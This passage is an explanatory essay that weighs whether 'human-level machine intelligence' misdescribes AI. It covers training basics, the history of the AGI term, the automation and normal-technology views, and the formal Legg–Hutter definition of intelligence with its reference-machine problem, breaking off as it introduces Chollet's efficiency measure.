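# Is "human-level machine intelligence" a misleading way to describe AI?

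## What "human-level" means and where the idea came from

Human-level machine intelligence is a common name for artificial intelligence (AI) that performs as well as people do over some stated range of tasks. Researchers, company executives and journalists often treat it as a point on a path where AI systems start out below people, draw level with them, and then surpass them. Critics say this picture misdescribes the technology, for several different reasons. Judging those reasons requires some knowledge of how engineers build the systems and what the people who first set the goal had in mind.

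### How a model learns from examples

Almost every AI system in the news today is built with machine learning. Engineers write a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A second procedure sets these numbers by working through examples, so the engineers don't write out the rules for a job themselves. The program and its parameters together are called the model.

Suppose the job is to separate spam from ordinary email. This is a task: a piece of work with inputs (emails), outputs (a verdict on each) and some way of judging success. Developers start with a stock of emails that people have already sorted. For each one the model outputs a probability of spam, and its first outputs are close to guesses, because the parameters start at random values. The developers also choose an objective, the quantity that training adjusts the model to improve. Here it is the average error over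 the $N$ examples:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for email number $i$, $y_i$ is the correct label, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the gap between the two. Calculus gives, for each parameter, the direction of change that lowers $L$. The computer shifts every parameter a little way in that direction,

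$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Then it repeats the calculation (in practice on a small batch of examples at a time) until the error stops falling much. Large models have billions of parameters, and nobody chooses their values by hand.

A low error on the training examples proves little, since a model with enough parameters can in effect store the answers. Developers therefore keep some cases out of training and measure the error on those. To compare systems from different companies, they use a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, but public test questions can leak into the training examples, so a model may have stored those answers too. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that scores models on a combined index, gave more weight to private tests for roughly this reason.

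Training methods differ mainly in where the right answer comes from. In supervised learning, people supply it for every example, as with the sorted emails. Training then pushes the model's outputs towards those answers.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their training by predicting the next word in a text. This is a form of self-supervised learning because the correct answer, the word that comes next, is already in the text.

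In reinforcement learning, the model produces some behaviour without an answer to copy, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers usually apply it to a language model already trained to predict words in a great deal of text, to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions or carries out long jobs such as writing software.

### Human-like, human-level and superintelligent

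A human-like system thinks as people do, whereas a human-level system gets results as good as people's, by whatever means. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through far more positions than any person could consider, so it was better than human at chess without being much like a human player. Conversely, a psychologist's program that learns the past tense of English verbs, and makes a small child's mistakes as it learns, may be quite human-like but useless for any adult's work.

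In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a set of levels for grading AI systems. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Morris explains that they deliberately graded systems on what they can do and left open how they do it, although she thinks the "how" raises important scientific questions.

"Human-level" is also incomplete until someone specifies which tasks and which people to compare. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser treats a system's level of ability and its generality as separate dimensions. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow. The first large language models could barely hold a conversation, but they were general in that users could give them almost any request. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI with broad, roughly human-level ability,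 though definitions vary considerably.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as intelligence that greatly exceeds people's in virtually all domains of interest. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains in Musser's article that many people who now talk of AGI mean superintelligence, or something like consciousness. The early advocates of AGI expected it to lead to superintelligence because they saw no reason why ability should stop at the human level, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser is "an arbitrary point."

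### From Turing's game to OpenAI's charter

People were measuring machines against humans before the name "artificial intelligence" existed. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about $10^9$ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes.

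The game tests only the machine's typed answers, so its inner workings do not count. But the machine has to pass for a person, which includes imitating human weaknesses. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

Turing pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would be given away at once by his arithmetic, and that a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a man does. He called this objection to the imitation game very strong, and replied only that nobody need worry about it if some machine does play the game well. The game is therefore at best a sufficient test of thinking, because a capable machine could fail it by doing arithmetic too quickly.

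Turing also guessed fairly well how such machines would be built. He suggested that engineers could program something like a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and educate it. Part of the teaching would use signals of reward and punishment to make the preceding behaviour more or less likely to recur, much as reinforcement learning does. He thought teaching by these signals alone would be slow, since each carries so little information. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine. Near the end of the paper, he hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", which is closer to the present idea of human-level AI than the imitation game is.

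Five years later, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name and a programme. It asked for two months and ten men, and started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. McCarthy and his colleagues wanted to build machines that could work with language, develop abstract ideas, tackle problems that only people could solve at the time, and make themselves better. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer.

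McCarthy and colleagues set out two aims in one paragraph and did not choose between them. The first, simulating the features of intelligence, is about making machines human-like. The second, solving problems that only people could solve, is about performance, and a machine could meet it in a way quite unlike a person's. They did not name a level for machines to reach.

The early ambitions were still broad. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the four proposers, predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". By the late 1990s much of the field had settled on single tasks such as chess, and some researchers were unhappy about it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that these researchers adopted the term AGI to get back to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI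 at the time, remembers it as a pejorative, used to divide colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on narrow problems.

In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would cause trouble, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned afterwards that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on the future of weapons. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

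Goertzel and Pennachin's own definition, which TRT World reproduces, does not compare machines with people. It requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied settings, and the ability to learn to solve new problems that the system did not know about when its makers built it. Goertzel never thought the name was a perfect fit. He concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, and that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is.

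As the term spread, the range of tasks it covered shrank. Robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, and Mitchell notes that common definitions of AGI then dropped physical tasks. They came to cover only cognitive tasks, and later only what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Minsky's machine had to be able to grease a car, which many later definitions don't require.

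The best-known definition of AGI today comes from the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems must do better than humans, not just match them, at most of this work but not all of it. They must also work without constant supervision. Like the employment test that the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, the definition measures AI by work that people pay for. It does not require a system to think like a person, and the word "intelligence" appears only in the term being defined.

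OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at paid work, but both the press and OpenAI have also described it in terms of intelligence. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), which covered the charter when it was new, described the goal as making machines smarter than people. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet the first definition without meeting the second, since it might outperform people at most paid work but remain poor at much else that people count as being smart.

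OpenAI has recently relied less on the term AGI. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but omits the charter's definition of AGI. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets the new document as deliberately making AGI less important.

### What leading systems can do at the end of 2026

OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, but the newest models have a mixed record. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days of one another. By Anthropic's account, in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, its Claude Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder and in eight days produced a working operating system that boots on a laptop. The same model scored only 51.4% on AutomationBench,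 a benchmark of business workflows on which the best score was 53.9%. Artificial Analysis has dropped GPQA Diamond, a respected test of scientific reasoning, because models were scoring close to the maximum. AI can also do some physical work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports a 96% success rate for a Google DeepMind system that sorts parts on live Mercedes-Benz lines, though that is one narrow job. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the new models on 206 professional tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that Astra solves extremely hard problems yet often misses what the user wanted. Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT* reports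 that even with GPT-6, ChatGPT still invents sources and loses track of instructions in long conversations.

### The objections and the reply

Supporters of the automation view hold that machine learning aims to automate tasks that people would otherwise do, and that everyone should describe and judge AI in those terms. Some critics object that intelligence has no clean definition, so "human-level intelligence" is not a definite goal for a machine to reach. Others deny that every person and machine can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and conclude that AI cannot simply match humanity and then surpass it. Supporters of the yardstick view grant that human-level intelligence is vague but maintain that it is still a meaningful and useful measure of AI.

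## The case that machine learning aims at automating tasks

The best support for the automation view is the way the field defines learning. In his 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that a program learns from experience $E$ if that experience makes it better at some class of tasks $T$, according to a performance measure $P$. For the spam filter, $E$ is the sorted emails, $T$ is sorting new ones, and $P$ could be the share it sorts correctly. The definition doesn't refer to intelligence or people, but nobody can apply it without naming a task and a way to score it.

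### What a better score measures

Training is also defined by a single task. The formula for the average error uses only that task's inputs, its correct answers, and a penalty that developers choose to set how much each kind of mistake matters. People may have supplied the answers, but the formula has no term for general ability.

Eric Siegel, a consultant and former Columbia University professor, rests much of his case against the term "AI" on this fact. In supervised learning, as Siegel (2019) explains in *AI is a Big Fat Lie*, the only sign that a change has improved the model is a better score on labelled examples. Siegel imagines a neural network (a model that arranges its calculations in layers) that identifies 90% of the trucks in a set of images. After some improvements, a new version identifies 95%. If the images contain 1,000 trucks, the network now misses 50 of them where it used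 to miss 100, so its errors have halved. In the formula, with a penalty of 1 for each miss and 0 for each success, the average falls from 0.10 to 0.05. (Actual training needs a smoother penalty, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves a count of misses exactly where it was.)

A firm that counts trucks at a toll gate could calculate how much money that improvement is worth. But the figure doesn't show whether the network can recognise a bicycle or plan a delivery route. It doesn't even fully measure truck recognition, since a network that labelled every object a truck would find 100% of the trucks.

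AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins, is a real case of the same problem. Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley and Inria Paris, describes it in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026). He and his colleagues wanted to know whether two properties of proteins tend to occur together. Laboratories had measured too few structures to tell, so the team used about 200 million structures that AlphaFold had predicted. AlphaFold is very accurate on average, but the confidence interval they got was narrow and lay far from the true value. Jordan suspects that AlphaFold's training data contained few proteins of the relevant kind. The team's remedy, prediction-powered inference, uses a small set of laboratory measurements to correct the estimate and its margin of error. So a good average score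 on a task may not hold for part of that task, let alone for a different one.

Even an ability that looks broad can rest on a narrow task with plenty of data. In 2011, IBM's Watson beat the two leading human champions of the quiz show Jeopardy, which Siegel calls the most amazing thing he had seen a computer do. IBM trained it on 25,000 questions from earlier shows, with their answers. Watson's core task was to predict, yes or no, whether a candidate answer was correct. By testing thousands of candidates until one got a confident yes, it could answer questions on almost any topic. Siegel also concluded that computers would not learn to converse like people, because nobody had labelled examples of "talking like a person", but that forecast now looks wrong.

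### Unaided work as a measure of worth

Siegel argues in Forbes' *The AI Paradox* that automation is the goal of any machine, and so of machine learning. People build machines to do work they would otherwise have to do themselves, so a machine's value depends on how much it can do unaided. He therefore wants buyers to judge a system by its autonomy rather than its intelligence, meaning how much work it can take over and how far people must stay involved.

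By this measure, generative AI is less autonomous than systems that look far less human, which is the paradox of Siegel's title. A bank's software approves or declines a card payment instantly, and no employee looks at the decision. Other systems choose which advertisement to show, set the price of a flight or pick which restaurants to inspect. Generative AI writes text and computer code, but Siegel says that someone generally has to review each thing it produces. He advises companies to give prediction projects at least as high a priority as most generative ones.

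Autonomy has an advantage over intelligence as a measure. A bank can count the payments its software decides alone and add up the cost of the wrong decisions. But Siegel's premise is too broad as a general theory of machines. A telescope does what no number of people could do by hand, so it doesn't replace work that people would otherwise do. Siegel acknowledges that machine learning can also do some things that humans can't.

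His measure also mixes a system's ability with people's tolerance for its mistakes. Companies let software choose advertisements because a bad choice costs them almost nothing, and Siegel himself describes such jobs as more forgiving. Software that gave legal advice might make fewer errors and still need a lawyer to check every page. The need for supervision can also change. If Anthropic's account of Claude building an operating system over eight days is right, it is hard to believe that a person reviewed each line as it appeared.

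A bigger difficulty is that autonomy alone cannot rank machines, since a thermostat that runs for years without help would score highly. Siegel also has to count the amount of work, and comparing a million card approvals with one legal contract requires a common unit. The obvious candidates are money and hours of human labour, and using hours of labour makes people the standard of comparison again. Siegel defines AGI as a machine that can do almost anything a human can, and he calls it "supreme autonomy", which puts human-level AI at the top of his own scale. He rejects it as a goal because he thinks it is infeasible for the foreseeable future and very hard to test. Both reasons are separate from the claim that machines exist to automate.

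### Jordan's alternative to automation

Jordan dislikes the human standard as much as Siegel does, but he doesn't want to replace it with automation. In a 2018 essay he distinguished "human-imitative AI" from two other projects: intelligence augmentation, in which services such as search and translation extend what people can do, and intelligent infrastructure, in which networks of data and computing make transport, medicine or commerce work better. He argued that neither project depended on first building machines that imitate people.

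Jordan (2025), in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, criticizes the field for using the word "intelligence" as a "North Star" and individual human cognition as its baseline. A chatbot's fluency comes from the vast number of people whose writing it was trained on, so although it seems to be a single humanlike entity, Jordan thinks one could just as well compare it to a culture. If so, it is odd to test a language model against one person, because the model draws on the writing of millions.

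He prefers to think of AI systems as markets in which people and machines take part, and he gives the approval of new products as an example. Suppose, for illustration, that a trial costs a drug company \$10 million, that a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and that any drug that passes earns \$1 billion. A company can then expect to earn $0.05\times 1000-10=40$ million dollars by submitting a drug it knows is useless. Companies will therefore submit useless drugs, and many will reach the market. A better prediction model at the regulator would lower the 5%, but companies would still expect to profit from useless drugs until the chance fell to 1%.

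The regulator can instead change the terms. Let $W$ be the amount a company gets back for each dollar it stakes on a trial. The regulator offers only contracts for which

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,W \mid \text{the drug is useless}\,]\le 1$$

With a 5% chance of a lucky pass, a company may then earn at most 20 times its stake, or \$200 million on a \$10 million trial, so a useless drug brings no profit on average. Statisticians call a quantity like $W$ an e-value. Jordan reports that he, Stephen Bates and two others proved that contracts in this kind of problem remove the incentive to cheat if and only if their options can take the form of e-values. The important measure in this example is how many bad drugs the whole arrangement lets through, not any single participant's intelligence or any machine's autonomy.

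Jordan and Siegel disagree most plainly over jobs. Siegel credits software for the work it takes over from people. Jordan says on Machine Learning Street Talk that he wants the technology to create jobs, not just do things for us. He sits on the board of United Masters, whose software matches musicians with listeners and with brands that need songs. Musicians get paid when a brand uses their songs. Jordan counts it as an AI system that has created jobs and says it has signed over 1.5 million musicians, though he gives no figures for what they earn.

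The two men are much closer on how to judge a working system. Jordan recalls visiting Amazon around 2000, when its models were predicting which ships would be late and which parts would therefore be missing. If someone asks whether such a system understands logistics, Jordan's response is "who cares?", because it reduced uncertainty enough for Amazon to plan its stock.

### Intelligence as a goal that the field neglected

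Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, holds that the neural networks of the 2010s succeeded by fitting functions to data, much as students fit a curve to measurements in a physics class, and that this is not human-level intelligence. He contrasts function-fitting with building a model of how something works and reasoning with it. For example, if blowing air into a balloon raises a lever, a computer with enough measurements can learn a function that predicts the lever's height from the amount of air. But the function contains nothing about the mechanism, so it can't be used to work out what happens if somebody pinches the balloon.

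Darwiche argues that part of the progress came from a change in what counts as success. Early researchers on machine translation compared their programs with a perfect human translation, because governments were the main customers and a mistake could cause a political crisis. Someone who reads no French and wants the gist of a French web page compares the program with having no translation at all. A system can do very well by the web user's standard without understanding the text, so Darwiche thinks these developments should be described as "automation" more than "AI".

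But Darwiche regrets the change of aim that Siegel would welcome. Siegel thinks the term "artificial intelligence" has no place in science or engineering, while Darwiche regards understanding intelligence as a serious scientific project and worries that commercial success has drawn researchers away from it. If Darwiche is right, "human-level" is a poor description of what the systems have achieved but a reasonable name for something the field should still pursue.

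Darwiche's argument also has a gap, which he partly acknowledges. He accepts that a function from inputs to outputs can capture every behaviour, intelligent or not, so the fact that machine learning only fits functions does not by itself limit what it can do. An ability would have to be out of reach for some other reason, such as its function being too large to store or too hard to learn from the available data. Darwiche left open how many abilities that would rule out. He was writing before ChatGPT, and trained networks can handle far more tasks now.

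Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus more on what happens after a model is built than on what happens inside it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet and reject treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They use "normal technology" to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it, without implying that its effects will be small.

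In slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes between the invention of a method, the products that companies make with it, and the spread of those products. A large language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses one is a product. The editor begins to spread when individuals use it to make simple apps, and it spreads further when people change how they do things to suit it. He notes that tests of a model don't show whether the products are useful. For example, the truck recogniser's 95% score doesn't show whether the toll company's cameras are good enough to use it, or whether the staff trust it.

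This is a weaker claim than Siegel's. It is about how fast AI changes the world and who stays in control, and it allows for very capable machines. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over a few decades to AGI or something close to it, though it concedes that this interpretation may be mistaken. Siegel, by contrast, denies that research is making any concrete progress towards AGI.

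### Three meanings of "goal"

When people say that machine learning aims at automating tasks, they may mean what a training objective rewards, what researchers intend, or what users want. These are nearly the same for a spam filter, because its objective rewards sorting email correctly, which is also what its developers intend and its users want. Many of Siegel's examples are of this kind, so it is easy to miss the shift from one meaning to another.

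For a language model, the objectives and the jobs come apart. In the first and longest stage of training, the penalty for each word is

$$\ell=-\log p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave to the word $w_t$ that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. This fits Mitchell's definition perfectly, with next-word prediction as the task and the average penalty as the performance measure. But hardly anyone wants to automate the job of guessing the next word in an existing text. Developers set this task because a model trained on it turns out to be useful for other things. Reinforcement learning comes later and can use rewards much closer to real work, such as whether a program runs.

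So training does improve a score at a task for every kind of model, which makes this a good description of the method. For a spam filter, that task is the work somebody wants done, but this isn't true of the main stage of training for the best-known systems. Mitchell's definition covers only improvement at the tasks in $T$, so it can't determine what else a model learns along the way. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, object that talk of AGI lets a program that is good at predicting words pass for one that can do science or fill gaps in social services. They are right that skill at predicting words doesn't imply those abilities, but the definition doesn't rule them out either, so only tests of the models on those jobs could settle the question.

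Automation poorly describes what researchers intend. The Dartmouth founders wanted machines to simulate every feature of intelligence, and OpenAI, under its charter, aims for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In *The Great AI Myth* (Forbes, 2024), Siegel accepts that OpenAI consistently states AGI as its goal. He also reports that at Davos in 2026, the head of Google DeepMind gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, while Anthropic's chief executive expected it in 2026 or 2027.

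Critics can answer that such statements are publicity. Jordan calls AGI a "PR term". Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, say that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of the people offering them. They cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined it by whether a system could generate \$100 billion in profit. Publicity may explain some of what chief executives say, but it is a less likely explanation for the researchers who took up the term when most of their colleagues had limited themselves to single tasks. Jordan also complains that AI researchers often have no clearer goal than to imitate human intelligence and make it more powerful, which implies that they do have this aim.

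Automation and human-level AI are compatible aims in OpenAI's charter. The company wants machines to outperform people at most paid work, which means automating on an enormous scale, and it uses human performance as the benchmark for how much.

Users want different things. A phone company that predicts which customers are about to leave wants a list of names and has no reason to care whether the software is intelligent. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a proof may want to understand it, in which case automating the work would defeat the purpose. Jordan expects most people to switch off an assistant that constantly whispers in their ear, because they want to think for themselves. Augmentation describes these wishes better than automation does.

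### Whether to talk about tasks instead

The automation view can serve as advice regardless of what anyone intends. In Harvard Business Review's *The AI Hype Cycle Is Distracting Companies*, Siegel says that most machine learning projects fail to deliver value, often because nobody has specified how the predictions will improve the business. He wants companies to say "machine learning" instead of "AI" and to name the decision that the software will change, such as which card payments to block. The advice is sensible, but his evidence that the name matters is weak because he does not compare projects labeled "AI" with projects labeled "machine learning". He also makes his living by helping companies deploy machine learning.

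Siegel hopes that plainer language will help companies automate more, but Bender and Hanna recommend the word "automation" for a more political reason. They hope that it will make automation easier to refuse by prompting people to ask what is being automated, who benefits and who answers for the mistakes. They mention California governor Gavin Newsom's suggestion that AI could solve the state's homelessness. Replacing "AI" with "automation" in that suggestion raises the question of which part of the work of housing people the software would do.

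Calling AI "normal" has drawn more resistance. The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and insists that we urgently need to prepare for AI and develop proper governance. Readers' motives don't count against the essay, but the need to prepare does point to a limit of describing AI task by task. A bank choosing fraud software knows which task it wants done and should ignore talk of human-level intelligence. A government planning schools or unemployment insurance for the next twenty years can't list the tasks in advance. It needs an estimate of how much human work machines will be able to do, which it can't get from a list of what they can do today.

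## The case that intelligence has no clean definition

Psychologists have studied intelligence for more than a century without agreeing on a definition, and some critics conclude that "human-level intelligence" doesn't refer to any definite level. It still sounds like the right thing for a government planning decades ahead to forecast, because "intelligence" is the everyday word for an ability that carries over from one job to another.

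### What the experts answered

In 1986 the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman published *What Is Intelligence?*, in which about two dozen experts gave about two dozen different definitions of the term. Sternberg has remarked that, viewed narrowly, there are almost as many definitions of intelligence as experts defining it. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter quote this remark before listing some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers.

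Some of the definitions explain little. Lewis Terman, who adapted the first modern intelligence test for American children, called intelligence the ability to carry on abstract thinking, but "abstract thinking" then needs a definition too. V. A. C. Henmon included "knowledge possessed", by which a library might count as intelligent. Edwin Boring said that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure.

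Other differences are more serious. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly but can't yet do much. If intelligence is the ability to solve problems now, the adult is more intelligent. But Herbert Woodrow defined it as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and by that definition the child may be more intelligent. The same difficulty arises with a chatbot that answers medical questions well, but only after training on more text than any doctor could read. Anne Anastasi defined intelligence as the combination of abilities that a person needs to survive and advance within a particular culture, and it's unclear what advancing within a culture would mean for a chatbot.

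Legg and Hutter nevertheless think pessimism about definitions has gone too far. They cite a statement by 52 experts, who agreed that intelligence is a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. Standard intelligence tests also give stable scores that predict how well people do in their studies. So psychologists can measure something useful in people without settling what to call it.

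That success doesn't carry over to machines, because an IQ score only compares a person with other people, whose average is set at 100. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure that would apply equally to a person, a dog or a chess program, so they looked for features that most of the definitions share and found three: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it has to do with success at some goal, and it depends on adapting to different goals and environments. They combined these by defining intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

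It is a sensible summary, but it doesn't specify which environments belong in the range or how much each of them should count.

### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter then turned the sentence into mathematics. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guess is an action, the fallen coins are an observation and the money is a reward. Chess, an exam or a day's work can take the same form. Their measure of the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

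$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent $\pi$ is any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons. Each environment $\mu$ is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward. The set $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.

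$K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because there is usually no shorter way to produce it than to write it out. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight in the total, so each extra bit of complexity halves that weight. If $K=10$, the environment's reward is multiplied by 1/1024.

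Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. A test might ask what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, and 58 would be marked wrong, even though the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ fits the data perfectly, giving 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k=1$ to 4 and 58 for $k=5$.

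The measure produces reasonable rankings in easy cases. Deep Blue scores very low because it gets a high reward only at chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which past actions brought rewards will score higher. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had already designed, scores highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

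No computer can run AIXI or calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can work out $K$ in every case. Legg and Hutter accept this, and think a definition of intelligence may be impractical in the same way as the definition of a random sequence. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularities, although they can only ever test for some.

Legg and Hutter's definition of machine intelligence is the best-known formal one, but it can't be used to say where human level is, because they don't know what a person would score. They expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but they suggest that a person's score might not be high compared with some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

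### The choice hidden in K

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so to fix $K$, Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer on which the programs run. They argue that the choice hardly matters. Any universal machine can imitate any other given a translation program, so changing machines can raise $K$ by at most the length of that program, which they say is small for reasonable machines.

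A thousand extra bits make little difference to a file whose complexity $K$ is a billion bits. But the formula weights each environment by $2^{-K}$, so a change of just 10 bits multiplies or divides that weight by about a thousand. The environments with small $K$ also count the most.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent B earns 0.4 and 1.0. If one reference machine gives the environments complexities of 1 and 4, their weights are 1/2 and 1/16, and A scores

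$$\tfrac12\times0.9+\tfrac1{16}\times0.1\approx0.456$$

Another machine might swap the complexities, and then B overtakes A:

| | First environment | Second environment | Score with K = 1 and 4 | Score with K = 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.456 | 0.106 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.263 | 0.525 |

Switching reference machines has reversed the order of A and B, even though neither agent has changed. Switching from inches to centimetres, by contrast, never changes which of two people is taller. The reversal took a change of only three bits, and a translator between two real programming languages is far longer than that.

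This is only a two-term illustration, and the real sum has infinitely many terms, which might in principle even things out. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that they don't. (Their version of the measure counts later rewards for less and allows a slightly wider class of environments.)

One of their proofs starts with an AIXI built for some reference machine, and an environment where that agent's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate this environment, so it is in the sum, and another reference machine can be chosen that gives it nearly all the weight. Measured with that second machine, the supposedly most intelligent agent scores close to 0, while every agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1.

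Leike and Hutter also proved the reverse. For any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. This machine puts a great deal of weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to its habits, but gives no further reward once it departs from them. If AIXI starts from these weights, it will copy almost any habit, because under them a departure would probably end all reward. An AIXI built this way can score close to the minimum on the original measure.

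Leike and Hutter proved that when $E$ contains all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. This is because wherever two agents first act differently, there's an environment that rewards one of them from then on and punishes the other. An agent therefore can't score higher than another whatever the weights. If two agents ever earn different rewards, either can score higher, depending on the weights.

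These results undermine an earlier claim about the theory. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter described AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined". Three years later, he and Leike called it a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the reference machines in the proofs are deliberately unnatural. Nobody would normally choose a programming language in which the shortest programs describe a world that punishes a particular agent. Allowing only natural machines would be the obvious remedy, but Leike and Hutter report that an earlier attempt to define these failed. Another option is to require short translators to and from a trusted machine, but someone would still have to choose that machine.

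So Leike and Hutter have proved that the formula does not fix a ranking by itself, but not that two sensible reference machines would give different rankings in ordinary cases. Perhaps the formula would rank Deep Blue below a flexible learner in every language that programmers actually use, which would be enough for many purposes. But that would be of little help in comparing a closely matched person and machine that are good at different things, which is the case that matters for human-level AI.

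### Efficiency instead of achievement

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed a different kind of definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can buy skill at almost any single task. One way is to write the solution into the program, and another is to supply enough practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it had. In simplified form, a system's credit for learning a task is

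$$\frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

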